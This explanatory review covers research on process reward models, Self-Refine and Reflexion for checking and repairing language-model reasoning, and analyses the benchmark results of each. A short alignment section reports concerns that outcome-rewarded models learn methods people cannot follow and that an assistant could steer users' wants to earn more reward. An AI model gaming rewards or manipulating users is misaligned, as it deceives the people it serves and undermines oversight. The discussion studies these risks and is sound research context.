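Lightman and colleagues also used the artificial labeller to test their form of active learning, in which the model's current weaknesses determine which solutions to label next. A small PRM, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 more solutions for each problem. They filled 80% of the new training set with the most convincing wrong-answer solutions, and the rest with the most convincing of the remaining solutions. They estimate that this made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Retraining the selecting model along the way, as they had done when collecting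 PRM800K, was unstable for reasons they couldn't find, and it brought no improvement.

### Exams the models had not seen

Lightman and colleagues tested whether the large verifiers worked outside MATH, using 234 questions from recent American tests: three Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which cover first-year university material, and the AMC mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

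| | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

Each exam had only 45 to 84 questions, so the individual gaps are uncertain, but the PRM came first on every exam. The ORM's small overall lead over voting comes entirely from the AMC questions, which most resemble the MATH problems it trained on. On the three AP exams, it did worse than voting, which uses no verifier.

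### The alignment argument

Lightman and colleagues also preferred process supervision for safety reasons. A model rewarded only for results may learn any method that gets them, including one that people can't follow or wouldn't approve of. Rewarding each step encourages reasoning that a person has endorsed and can read. Safer methods often perform somewhat worse, which researchers call an alignment tax. Process supervision gave better results in their experiments, so they described its alignment tax as negative.

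Uesato and colleagues had made a related argument about tampering. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could get more reward by steering them towards wants that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action as it is taken, its reward doesn't depend on later changes in what users want, so training doesn't encourage the assistant to cause those changes.

Lightman et al. (2023) found that a verifier trained on individual steps is better at picking solutions with right answers than one trained only on final answers. They deliberately never trained the generator on the verifier's scores, so the experiment cannot show how such training would change the generator's reasoning. They also graded the chosen solutions by final answer alone, so the results don't show whether the verifier chose better reasoning or just more right answers.

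Uesato and colleagues did train generators, with mixed results. When they took a model that had seen only a few worked examples and trained it on final answers, 12.4% of its solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step, even after an ORM had chosen among them. Training the same model on an ORM's scores cut this to 5.5%. When they started from a model already finetuned on human solutions, the rate was 3.8% with PRM scores and 3.4% with ORM scores. So training on a learned verifier's scores improved the reasoning, but step labels added nothing measurable. Uesato and colleagues expected the two methods to differ more outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can help produce a good result. They also cautioned that the written steps may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer.

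### Step labels without people

Few groups could afford 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the labellers with sampling. To label a step, a model called the completer finishes the solution eight times from the end of that step, and a program compares the eight answers with the answer key. The "hard" label marks the step as good if at least one answer is right, and the "soft" label is the share of answers that are right.

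With 256 candidates per problem, the PRM in *Math-Shepherd* beat an ORM by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points on MATH500, depending on the generator, and by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K. Training Mistral-7B on the PRM's step scores raised its GSM8K accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1%, while training it on an ORM's scores raised it to 81.8%. These tests again counted only final answers, so they don't settle the alignment question.

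Sampling eight continuations for every step takes a lot of computation. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce it with a binary search for the first error. They start from the middle of a wrong solution. If any continuation from there succeeds, the error is presumably in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Repeating this on that half finds the error among 16 steps in four rounds instead of 16. By also reusing old continuations, they produced 75 times as many labels with the same computation.

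Their main result is that Google's Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500. Most of the gain came from sampling 64 solutions per problem, since a plain majority vote over them scored 67.2%. Their verifier added 2.2 points to the majority vote's score. A process reward model (PRM) trained on PRM800K added only 0.4, possibly because its training labels were for another model's solutions.

Sampled continuations measure whether the completer can still reach the right answer from a step, so a wrong step can get a good label and a correct step can get a bad one. In the cookie problem, a draft might state that eight dozen is 80. A completer that ignores the 80 and recalculates will still get 6 cookies each, and the wrong step gets a good label. Suppose a completer recovers from a certain wrong step 10% of the time. With eight tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^8, so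 the step gets a good label under the hard version 57% of the time. If a problem is so difficult that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct step, all eight tries fail 43% of the time, and the correct step gets a bad label.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, make this distinction central. They call a model that predicts future success a value model, and argue that a PRM should judge the step itself. *SCAN* (2025) treats noise and computing cost as the two main problems with sampled labels. In August 2026, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* still considered obtaining reliable step labels the central challenge for PRMs. Sampling also requires an answer key, so it can't extend process supervision to questions without one.

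### How well PRMs find errors

Accuracy at choosing solutions only indirectly tests whether a PRM can find mistakes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a direct test, *ProcessBench*. They collected 3,400 solutions from 12 models and had people with doctoral-level mathematics mark the first error in each. They kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on it, and discarded about 30%.

Among labelled solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% had a faulty step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (the last two contain olympiad-level problems). Final-answer labels are nearly clean on the problems that Uesato and colleagues used, but close to useless as a guide to reasoning on the hardest sets. This supports their warning that an ORM may learn to recognise sound steps only on easy mathematics.

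ProcessBench measures how often a model locates the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts one with no errors. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two rates, so a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero. Zheng and colleagues found that existing PRMs, mostly trained on sampled labels, did poorly beyond GSM8K and MATH. General language models prompted to criticise each step did better.

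Zhang and colleagues then compared label sources directly, using PRMs with 7 billion parameters. The last row of the table shows their best PRM, which has 72 billion parameters. Its scores are from Zhou and Zhang (2025), *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*.

| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, 860,000 solutions | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
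| A prompted model, same solutions | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K), 264,000 examples | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Sampling and prompted model combined, 72 billion parameters | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |

Human labels transferred best to olympiad problems, although they were the fewest and covered only MATH. Sampled labels did best on GSM8K but much worse on the hard sets, as one would expect if completers often fail there even from correct steps. To train the strongest model, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which sampling and a prompted model agreed on where the error was. In a test, this filter discarded about 60% of the data, and the model trained on the rest was no less accurate than one trained on the prompted model's labels alone.

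But when the same PRMs chose the best of eight solutions, the order reversed. PRMs trained on sampled labels averaged 65.9% over seven benchmarks, those trained on the prompted model's labels 65.3%, and those trained on human labels 64.9%. All three fell short of a plain majority vote, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the test, which counts only final answers and so favors PRMs that accept solutions with bad reasoning and correct answers over PRMs that rightly reject them. They also found that many existing PRMs tended to give their lowest score to the final step, which suggests they were mostly judging the answer.

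Other comparisons also show smaller gains than in 2023. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three generators with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of problems. On average, a PRM beat an ORM by 1.0 to 1.6 points. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, the PRM's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 58.4% as the number of candidates increased from 128 to 512. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same kind of decline. A PRM was better at detecting early errors and a value model at detecting late ones, so Chen and colleagues trained one verifier to predict both correctness and future success. Its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 63.4% with more candidates.

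A specialised PRM may not be the best way to find errors. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that was only prompted to check solutions, averaged 87.9 on ProcessBench, against 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter PRM. Zhou and Zhang gave a prompted model algebra software and a logic solver. Their system averaged 74.1, but its scores varied less with difficulty and it beat the large PRM on OlympiadBench. It also explains why a step fails and passes the explanation back to the generator, whereas a PRM gives only a score.

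### From scoring a solution to repairing it

Even a bare score shows where a solution looks weakest. In October 2026, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, used that information for a simple form of repair:

1. The generator writes a full solution, and the PRM scores every step.
2. The system finds the lowest-scoring step and keeps everything before it.
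3. The generator writes the rest again from that point, without seeing the discarded part or any criticism of it.
4. The system repeats this up to three times, stopping early if two successive answers agree, and returns the most common answer among all the versions.

Restarting from a chosen step is halfway between resampling and repair, because it keeps part of the old attempt and samples the rest again. Restarting too late is worse than restarting too early, because it leaves the error in place, while restarting too early only discards some correct steps.

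Deng and colleagues labeled steps using the router of a mixture-of-experts model, so they needed neither people nor an answer key. Such a model contains many sub-networks called experts, and the router sends each token to a few of them. The team found that a step tends to be sounder when the router gives more of its probability to the experts it selects, and when this share fluctuates less. The first result held whether they averaged the share over the whole step or over its first three tokens. They turned these measurements into a confidence score for each step and trained a separate PRM to predict it, so that the method also works with models that have no router.

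Guided by this PRM, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 50.0% to 55.4% on MATH500 and from 49.3% to 54.3% on HumanEval. With a PRM trained on sampled continuations, the same procedure reached 52.2% and 51.2%. On tasks left out of its training, the new PRM also raised scores by about two points on average.

Some of this gain could come from generating more text. To check, Deng and colleagues compared restarts from a random step with restarts from the least confident step, this time using the router's confidence directly. Averaged over four benchmarks, three random restarts gained 0.5 to 1.2 points on three mixture-of-experts models, while restarts from the least confident step gained 4.4 to 5.6. The method also beat a majority vote over eight complete solutions, but that vote was a weak baseline. It raised one model's GSM8K score by only about a point, whereas voting over 40 samples had raised PaLM's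 by 18.

The signal behind these gains is weak. When Deng and colleagues restarted wrong solutions from every possible step, the least confident step was among the best places to restart 58.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% for a random step. The high figure for random choice suggests that many steps tie, perhaps because on some problems no restart succeeds. On average, restarts from the least confident step reached the right answer 4.3 percentage points more often than restarts from a random step, which directly raises the repair rate. The generators were also small and weak by 2026 standards. The gain could shrink or reverse with stronger generators, because the loop never checks whether the first answer was already right.

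## A model criticising and rewriting its own output: Self-Refine

The PRM-guided restarts just described give the generator a place to begin again, but no description of what was wrong. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the generator criticises its own draft in words and then rewrites it, without a trained verifier. The basic version is a form of intrinsic self-correction.

Self-Refine reports an average improvement of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. On grade-school mathematics, the only task with a single right answer, the improvement was at most 0.2 points.

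### The loop

The method needs one model and three prompts, each containing a few worked examples.

1. With the first prompt, the model reads the task and writes a draft.
2. With the second, it reads the task and the draft and writes feedback.
3. If the feedback meets the stopping condition, the system returns the draft.
4. Otherwise, with the third prompt, the model rewrites the draft, and the loop goes back to step 2.

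When rewriting, the model sees more than its latest draft. In symbols,

y(t+1) = M(p, x, y0, f0, y1, f1, …, yt, ft)

where M is the model, p the rewriting prompt, x the task, y0 to yt the drafts so far, and f0 to ft the feedback on each. Madaan and colleagues kept this whole history in view so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes.

The loop ran for at most four rounds. Each round adds two calls to the model, so a full run takes nine, including the call that writes the first version. Depending on the task, the loop stopped after a fixed number of rounds or when the feedback contained a stopping signal, such as a high enough score. It normally returned the last version. When the task was to invent acronyms, it returned the version the model had scored highest, because a change that made an acronym easier to pronounce could make it harder to spell. On this task, the system therefore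 used the model's own judgement to select a version as well as to repair it. In one run, the model gave its four successive acronyms 11, 17, 12 and 17 points out of 25.

The example feedback in the prompts was meant to be "specific" (it points at a particular part of the draft) and "actionable" (it proposes a change). For a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the feedback identifies the loop as slow brute force and proposes the formula N(N + 1)/2. The rewritten program is a single line that uses the formula, so for N = 1,000,000, one short calculation replaces a million additions.

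Both versions of that program return the right sum. In the code optimisation task, the model has to make working programs faster, so the results don't show whether a model can repair a program that gives wrong answers.

### Where the twenty points came from

The table gives scores before and after Self-Refine, in per cent.

| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
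| Code optimisation | Programs made faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Code readability | Variables with meaningful names | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Constrained generation | Required words included | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Sentiment reversal | Preference | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue replies | Preference | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
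| Acronyms | Preference | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |

The 21 gains average 18.7 points, with an average of 3.5 for the first two rows and 24.8 for the other five. None of the gains in mathematics is statistically significant. In code optimisation, the gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are significant, but ChatGPT's 3.6-point gain is not.

Points of preference also aren't the same unit as points of accuracy. For the last three tasks, GPT-4 chose the better of the first draft and the refined version, and each version's score is the share of comparisons it won. The GPT-4 dialogue scores, 25.4 and 74.6, add up to 100. If refined replies win 60% of comparisons and first drafts win 40%, the table records a gain of 20 points, although reversing only ten comparisons in a hundred would produce a tie. The scores also don't measure how much better the winning version was.

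The preferences seem real. Madaan and colleagues judged 150 pairs of outputs per task without knowing which output had been refined, and preferred the refined one by 75% to 21% on sentiment reversal, 48% to 20% on dialogue and 45% to 12% on acronyms. They were judging their own method, but the blinding limits how much that could have biased the results.

The code readability test had a different weakness. As Madaan and colleagues describe the procedure, the loop started from hard-to-read competition programs rather than from a first draft by the model, so the gain doesn't show whether criticism and rewriting work better than a single request to make the code readable.

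### Why mathematics did not move

For GSM8K, the model wrote its solutions as short Python programs. In one worked example from the prompts, twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than half a dozen plates at $6,000 each, and the task is to find the price of a cup. The faulty program returns $6,000, the price of a plate. The example feedback is a block-by-block review in which the first lines are marked correct and a later step is marked wrong because a cup and a plate don't cost the same. The rewritten program calculates the price as (6 × 6,000 − 1,200)/240, or $145.

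In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, even though the feedback prompt stated that the program contained an error. ChatGPT got about 25% of the problems wrong but reported an error in only 6% of cases, so it must have passed at least three quarters of its wrong solutions. Madaan and colleagues explain that an error in mathematics can be confined to one line or operation, and that the model can mistake a consistent-looking chain of reasoning for a correct one.

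Self-Refine then used the answer key as an oracle, so the model revised an answer only if the key showed it to be wrong. GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points, ChatGPT 1.4 and GPT-4 a reported 0.7, although GPT-4's printed scores, 92.9 and 93.8, differ by 0.9.

Madaan and colleagues present these larger gains as support for their explanation, but the gains are small for a system that is told which answers are wrong. Since such a system can't make correct answers wrong, dividing each gain by the share of wrong answers gives the repair rate over the whole loop, which is about 13% for GPT-3.5, 6% for ChatGPT and 10% to 13% for GPT-4. Even a perfect error detector would therefore have left most of the errors in place, because the models usually couldn't fix a solution when told it was wrong.

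According to one passage in the appendix, the correct label determined when the mathematics loop moved from one stage to the next. The passage doesn't limit this to the oracle experiment. If the main experiment also used labels this way, its gains of 0 to 0.2 points are even less impressive.

The appendix also compares Self-Refine with a corrector that Welleck and colleagues trained. With GPT-3 as the base model, Self-Refine solved 55.7% of GSM8K problems and the trained corrector solved 45.9%. But GPT-3 solved 52.0% without any refinement when it wrote its solutions as programs, so most of Self-Refine's lead probably comes from using that format.

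### How much the criticism contributes

Madaan and colleagues read 35 failures and 35 successes from mathematics and code optimisation. In 33% of the failures the feedback put the error in the wrong place, in 61% it proposed a bad fix, and in only 6% (about two cases) the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly. In 33% of the successes, the model still produced a better version from feedback that was partly wrong. The three categories of failure leave out feedback that finds nothing to correct, which is the usual outcome in mathematics, so the results may apply more to code.

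Self-Refine also tested different kinds of feedback. With ChatGPT on code optimisation, a single attempt scored 23.9%. Rewriting without feedback raised the score to 24.8%, generic feedback such as "Improve the efficiency of the code" to 26.0%, and specific feedback to 27.5%. The scores rise in the expected order, but each step is smaller than the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Another ablation on the same task showed a clearer difference. Two rounds of rewriting raised the score from 9.7% to 10.4% without feedback and to 15.6% with it.

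Feedback mattered most in sentiment reversal, where the model rewrites a review to express the opposite opinion. The score fell from 43.2% to 31.2% with generic feedback and to zero with none. For acronyms, it fell from 56.4% to 54.0% with generic feedback and to 48.0% with none.

Most of the benefit came early, at least in code optimisation and constrained generation. These are averages over the three models:

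| | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Constrained generation | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| Sentiment reversal | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |

In code optimisation, the first round produced 5.0 of the 6.8 points gained. The next two rounds together used twice as many calls as the first and added the remaining 1.8 points.

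The loop also needs a model that can follow its prompts. Vicuna-13B, a small open model trained on conversations, could write first drafts but often failed to produce feedback in the required format. Even when given ready-made feedback, it tended to repeat its draft or invent a conversation. When ChatGPT criticised and rewrote Vicuna's drafts instead, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.2% to 40.5%.

ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the same problems by itself, so discarding Vicuna's drafts would have worked far better for anyone with access to ChatGPT, though Madaan and colleagues call this arrangement promising. Part of the shortfall is presumably because ChatGPT tends to accept wrong solutions. A flawed draft may also have led it to repeat the mistake.

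### A weaker first prompt

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection, this one about the tasks where Self-Refine did well. If the feedback prompt contains requirements that the first prompt left out, the second version may be better only because the model has now been told what to do.

Huang and colleagues used the example of constrained generation, in which the model has to write a coherent text using 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt contained lists of words followed by sentences, but no instruction to include every word. In the feedback prompt, the model was asked which words were missing. Huang and colleagues added an instruction to the first prompt to write a reasonable paragraph that includes all of the words, and measured the share of words included.

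| | Model calls | First draft | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues, as published | 7 | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Same prompts, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 7 | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| Better first prompt | 7 | 81.8% | 75.1% |

One call with the better prompt beat seven calls with the original ones, and self-correction then made the result worse.

The rerun shows that the published gain depended on a poor first prompt. It doesn't isolate the effect of the missing requirement, because the new instruction also asks for a paragraph where the original examples were single sentences, and 30 words fit much more easily into a paragraph. The switch to paragraphs could also explain some of the fall to 75.1%, since the rewriting prompt still asked the model to improve "the sentence", which may have led it to shorten a paragraph and lose words.

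Kamoi and colleagues found worse mismatches in two other tasks. In dialogue, the first-draft prompt listed the qualities of a good reply, but described an interesting reply as one that is "not interesting" and an engaging one as "not very engaging". The feedback prompt then penalised dull replies. GPT-4's gain of 49.2 points in dialogue was the largest in the Self-Refine paper. In sentiment reversal, some first-draft examples turned a very positive review into a positive one, or a positive review into a neutral one, while the rewriting examples all aimed for the required opposite.

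They also point out that constrained generation is unusually easy to check, since anyone can look for the missing words. A model criticising its own work on such a task is in nearly the same position as one with a reliable external tool, so success there is weak evidence that self-criticism works on tasks where errors are hard to see.

The objection has since affected how researchers run Self-Refine as a baseline. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses generic feedback prompts for it, on the grounds that task-specific information can inflate its performance.

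This criticism applies less to code optimisation. The first prompt for that task paired slow programs with versions labelled as optimised, so the aim was clear from the start. But only the later prompts explained why the example programs were slow, and some of the gain could come from those explanations.

### What survives

Madaan and colleagues tested whether Self-Refine improves results only because it writes more versions. They had ChatGPT write four independent first drafts, and human judges compared one refined output with all four. The judges still preferred the refined output, even under the demanding requirement that it beat every draft. But four drafts take fewer calls than a full run of the loop, and all of them came from the first prompt, so any weakness in that prompt affected all four. The test also measured preference, which is not evidence about mathematics.

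For code optimisation, the appendix to "Self-Refine" includes results from an earlier system that wrote many programs and kept the best. That system scored 35.2% with 16 programs and 38.3% with 32, while Self-Refine with GPT-4 scored 36.0%. Self-Refine needed at most four rewrites and did not have to run and time each candidate. This is an advantage when running programs takes a lot of compute, although the comparison didn't match the two systems for total compute.

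*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) made the missing comparison between Self-Refine and majority voting in mathematics. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH500. Self-Refine ran for three rounds, and the majority vote used as many fresh solutions as could be generated with the same number of tokens. Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 6.3 points below the vote in all six combinations of model and dataset. Three of the differences were significant after correction for the several methods tested in each combination, though none would be after correction across the whole study.

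Mirzaei also reports the accuracy of a single solution written without random sampling. In five of the six settings, Self-Refine matched that accuracy exactly but generated about five to six times as many tokens. In the sixth, it was 2.6 points lower. Self-Refine had likewise left GPT-3.5's accuracy at 64.1% in 2023. Mirzaei's models were small, and the result covers only mathematics. As Mirzaei notes, open-ended writing has no majority answer to return, so self-criticism faces weaker alternatives there and may well outperform them.

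Huang and colleagues likewise allow that self-correction may work for style and safety, where a model may be able to judge its own response. People's preference for the refined reviews, replies and acronyms fits that view, but the problems with the prompts make the size of the benefit uncertain.

Results from newer models give Self-Refine only modest support. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems, including law and humanities essays, and graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items. Over five turns of unguided revision, the share of answers that met every item changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. Law was a partial exception, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

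When Lee and colleagues told the models which items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. When they instead added the full checklist to the revision prompts, without saying how to fix anything, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without the checklist. They conclude that the models can revise but often can't find what needs revising. However, the first prompt hadn't included the checklist either, so some of that jump may have occurred because, as in constrained generation, the model received the grading criteria only at the second attempt.

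## Learning from failed tests through written reflections: Reflexion

In mathematics, Self-Refine's critic could only read the solutions, and it usually approved wrong ones. Programs can also be run, which gives a critic more evidence. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes its own tests and runs its program on them. When a test fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong before it tries again.

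The model's weights (the numbers set in training) never change. Everything it "learns" is text that the system adds to the next prompt. Shinn and colleagues call this verbal reinforcement, by analogy with reinforcement learning, which would adjust the weights after each success or failure. (Later systems train the model that writes the notes.)

### The loop

Reflexion has four parts.

- The actor is a language model that writes the attempt.
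- The evaluator judges it. For code, the evaluator is a set of tests. For other tasks it can be an answer key, a hand-written rule or a prompted model.
- The self-reflection model reads the attempt and the verdict, then writes a few sentences about what failed and what to do differently.
- The memory keeps the latest one to three reflections so that the prompt stays short. For code it keeps one.

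The odd-numbers task from the first section can illustrate one episode. The program has to add up the odd numbers at even positions, counting positions from zero.

1. The model reads the task and writes tests, such as that [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12. The system discards any that aren't valid code and keeps at most six.
2. The actor writes a program. Suppose it adds up all the odd numbers.
3. The system runs the tests, and the program returns 13 instead of 12.
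4. The self-reflection model writes that the program never checks positions, so it wrongly added the 1 at position 3.
5. The actor sees the old program, the test results and the reflection, and writes a new program. The loop returns to step 3 until a program passes every test or the attempts run out.

The benchmark's own hidden tests then score the submitted program.

Step 1 is the weak point because the same model writes the tests and the program. If the model wrongly counts positions from one, it may write a program that returns 1 for [5, 8, 7, 1] and a test that expects 1, so the wrong program passes. If only the test contains the mistake, a correct program fails, and the model has to write a reflection explaining an error that doesn't exist.

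### The results on code

The table compares one attempt by GPT-4 with Reflexion using GPT-4, in per cent of problems solved.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetCode Hard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The 91% on HumanEval was a record in 2023 and made the method famous. Some of the other results in the table come from very few problems. LeetCode Hard is a set of 40 difficult programming questions, all released after GPT-4's training data ended, and Reflexion doubled the score by solving six instead of three. The HumanEval Rust test used only 50 problems, and Reflexion solved four more than the baseline. The baseline had a single attempt, while Reflexion made many calls to the model, so the table can't show whether fresh attempts using the same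 amount of compute would have done as well.

In *MAR*, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran the HumanEval experiment with one reflection and one retry per problem. GPT-4's score rose from 81.7% to 89.4%, close to the original result, and GPT-3.5's score rose from 67.1% to 76.4%.

Reflexion did not improve the results of StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, which solved 26% of HumanEval with or without it, averaged over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues concluded that only stronger models can specify useful corrections for themselves. Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find a product that fits a customer's request. They stopped that experiment after four trials because the scores weren't improving and the reflections weren't helpful. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Reflexion completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials,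 with a hand-written rule to detect when the model was stuck.

### Why accuracy fell on MBPP

Shinn and colleagues traced the drop on MBPP Python to the model's own tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

These figures, which Reflexion calls false positive rates, are the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas the term normally means the share of wrong programs that pass. In Reflexion's results, the TP and FP columns therefore add up to 100%, because both describe programs that passed, and the FN and TN columns do too, because both describe programs that failed.

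The usual rates follow from simple algebra if the columns describe first drafts, which the paper doesn't specify. On MBPP Python, 84% of the programs that passed were right, and so were 59% of those that failed. If *q* is the share that passed, and 80.1% of all first drafts were right, then

0.84q + 0.59(1 − q) = 0.801

and *q* is about 84%. The same calculation for the other benchmarks gives these approximate numbers for every 100 first drafts:

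| | HumanEval, Python | MBPP, Python | MBPP, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and passed the tests | 67 | 71 | 51 |
| Wrong, but passed | 1 | 14 | 10 |
| Right, but failed | 13 | 9 | 20 |
| Wrong, and failed | 19 | 6 | 19 |
| Change with Reflexion, in points | +10.9 | −3.0 | +4.5 |

On this reckoning, the self-written tests passed about 5% of the wrong programs on HumanEval and about 70% on MBPP Python.

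False acceptance alone can't explain the drop, though. A wrong program that passes was already wrong, so accepting it forgoes a repair but doesn't lower accuracy below that of the first drafts. MBPP Rust also had 16% wrong programs among those that passed, and accuracy there went up. For accuracy to fall, the model has to break programs that were right, and it only rewrites programs that fail their tests. On MBPP Python the tests sent about 9 right programs and only 6 wrong ones for rewriting. Fixing two and breaking five would produce the published result. On HumanEval, 19 wrong programs were open to repair, so there was far more to gain. (Some of the three-point drop may also be chance, since the paper gives no margin of error for it.)

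Shinn and colleagues considered false rejection the less harmful error because the model might notice that a test is wrong and keep its program. If the reconstruction is right, the model didn't do that reliably enough on MBPP.

*MapCoder* (2024), which presents a rival system, also reports that Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score on MBPP by about 3% and ChatGPT's by 26.3%. It attributes 15% of Reflexion's failures on MBPP and 8% on HumanEval to wrong self-written tests, so most of the failures must have had other causes, such as problems the model couldn't solve.

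### The ablation on fifty Rust problems

Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the reflections separately to see what each contributed, using 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust.

| | Solved | Problems out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 60% | 30 |
| Reflection without tests | 52% | 26 |
| Tests without reflection | 60% | 30 |
| Tests and reflection | 68% | 34 |

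Without tests, the model had no way to check whether its program was correct, so it kept editing programs that already worked. Removing the tests removed both the feedback and the stopping rule, so the experiment doesn't show which loss made the results worse.

In the version without reflections, the model still received the test results but went straight to rewriting its program. This version scored no better than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues reported that the tests and the compiler caught errors, but the rewritten programs didn't address them. They concluded that debugging by trial and error without reflection is ineffective on harder tasks.

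Fifty problems are too few to support a conclusion that broad. Each score has a margin of error of about 14 points. Comparing the versions problem by problem is more sensitive, but even then a difference of four problems is too small. At best, the full method solved every problem that the version without reflection solved, plus four more, and a split of four to nothing would happen by chance one time in eight. The eight-problem gap between reflection with tests and reflection without them is better evidence. It would be statistically significant if the version without tests solved no more than two problems that the full method missed. The ablation therefore gives fair support to the claim that reflection needs tests, but only weak evidence that adding reflection to tests helps.

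Mirzaei reran Reflexion on mathematics problems, where the model had no tests. After each attempt, Mirzaei asked the model whether its answer was correct and let it reflect only if it said no. The 1.5-billion-parameter model said yes on all 300 questions, so it never reflected and made only one attempt at each. When Mirzaei changed the published method to force three rounds of reflection, it was less accurate than a majority vote using the same amount of compute. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this modified version and Self-Refine trailed the vote by 3.6 to 10.1 points.

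### When the reflection is wrong

A failed test shows that the program and the test don't match, but the model still has to work out why, and its explanation can make the program worse. For example, the HumanEval function "double_the_difference" should add up the squares of the positive odd whole numbers in a list. In Ozer and colleagues' rerun, the first program failed, and the model's reflection misinterpreted the function's name as an instruction to double the difference between the elements. The model then rewrote the whole program to do that. In other cases, it kept reproducing the same faulty loop or off-by-one error.

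Ozer and colleagues replaced the single reflection with a debate among several prompted critics, and GPT-3.5's HumanEval score rose from 76.4% to 82.6%. The critics may not account for all of the gain, because the debate used about three times as many calls and appears to have allowed three attempts per problem instead of two.

Reflexion can get stuck repeating the same reflection. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, searched existing Reflexion logs for problems on which at least half of the reflections after the first were nearly word-for-word copies of an earlier one. They found this on 4 of 23 problems in HumanEval and 55 of 67 in WebShop. On one HumanEval task, the model wrote nine times that its search did not update its lower and upper bounds, but never identified an input that made the search run forever.

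Dixit and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to the feedback. A failed test shows an input and its expected output, while WebShop gives only a verdict on the whole attempt. This explanation is plausible and would account for the 2023 null result, but shopping and programming differ in many other ways.

They also tried automatically extracting the failing test and the type of error for the four stuck HumanEval problems and adding them to the reflection prompt. Every reflection then named the error, but the system still solved only two of the four problems, the same number as before. It solved both on the first attempt, before writing any reflection, so the better feedback did not lead to any repairs.

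### Which results used the answer key

Besides code, Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The evaluator compared each answer word for word with the answer key and passed the result, right or wrong, to the model. With the relevant articles supplied, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80%. When GPT-4 had to search for the articles itself, its accuracy rose from 39% to 51%.

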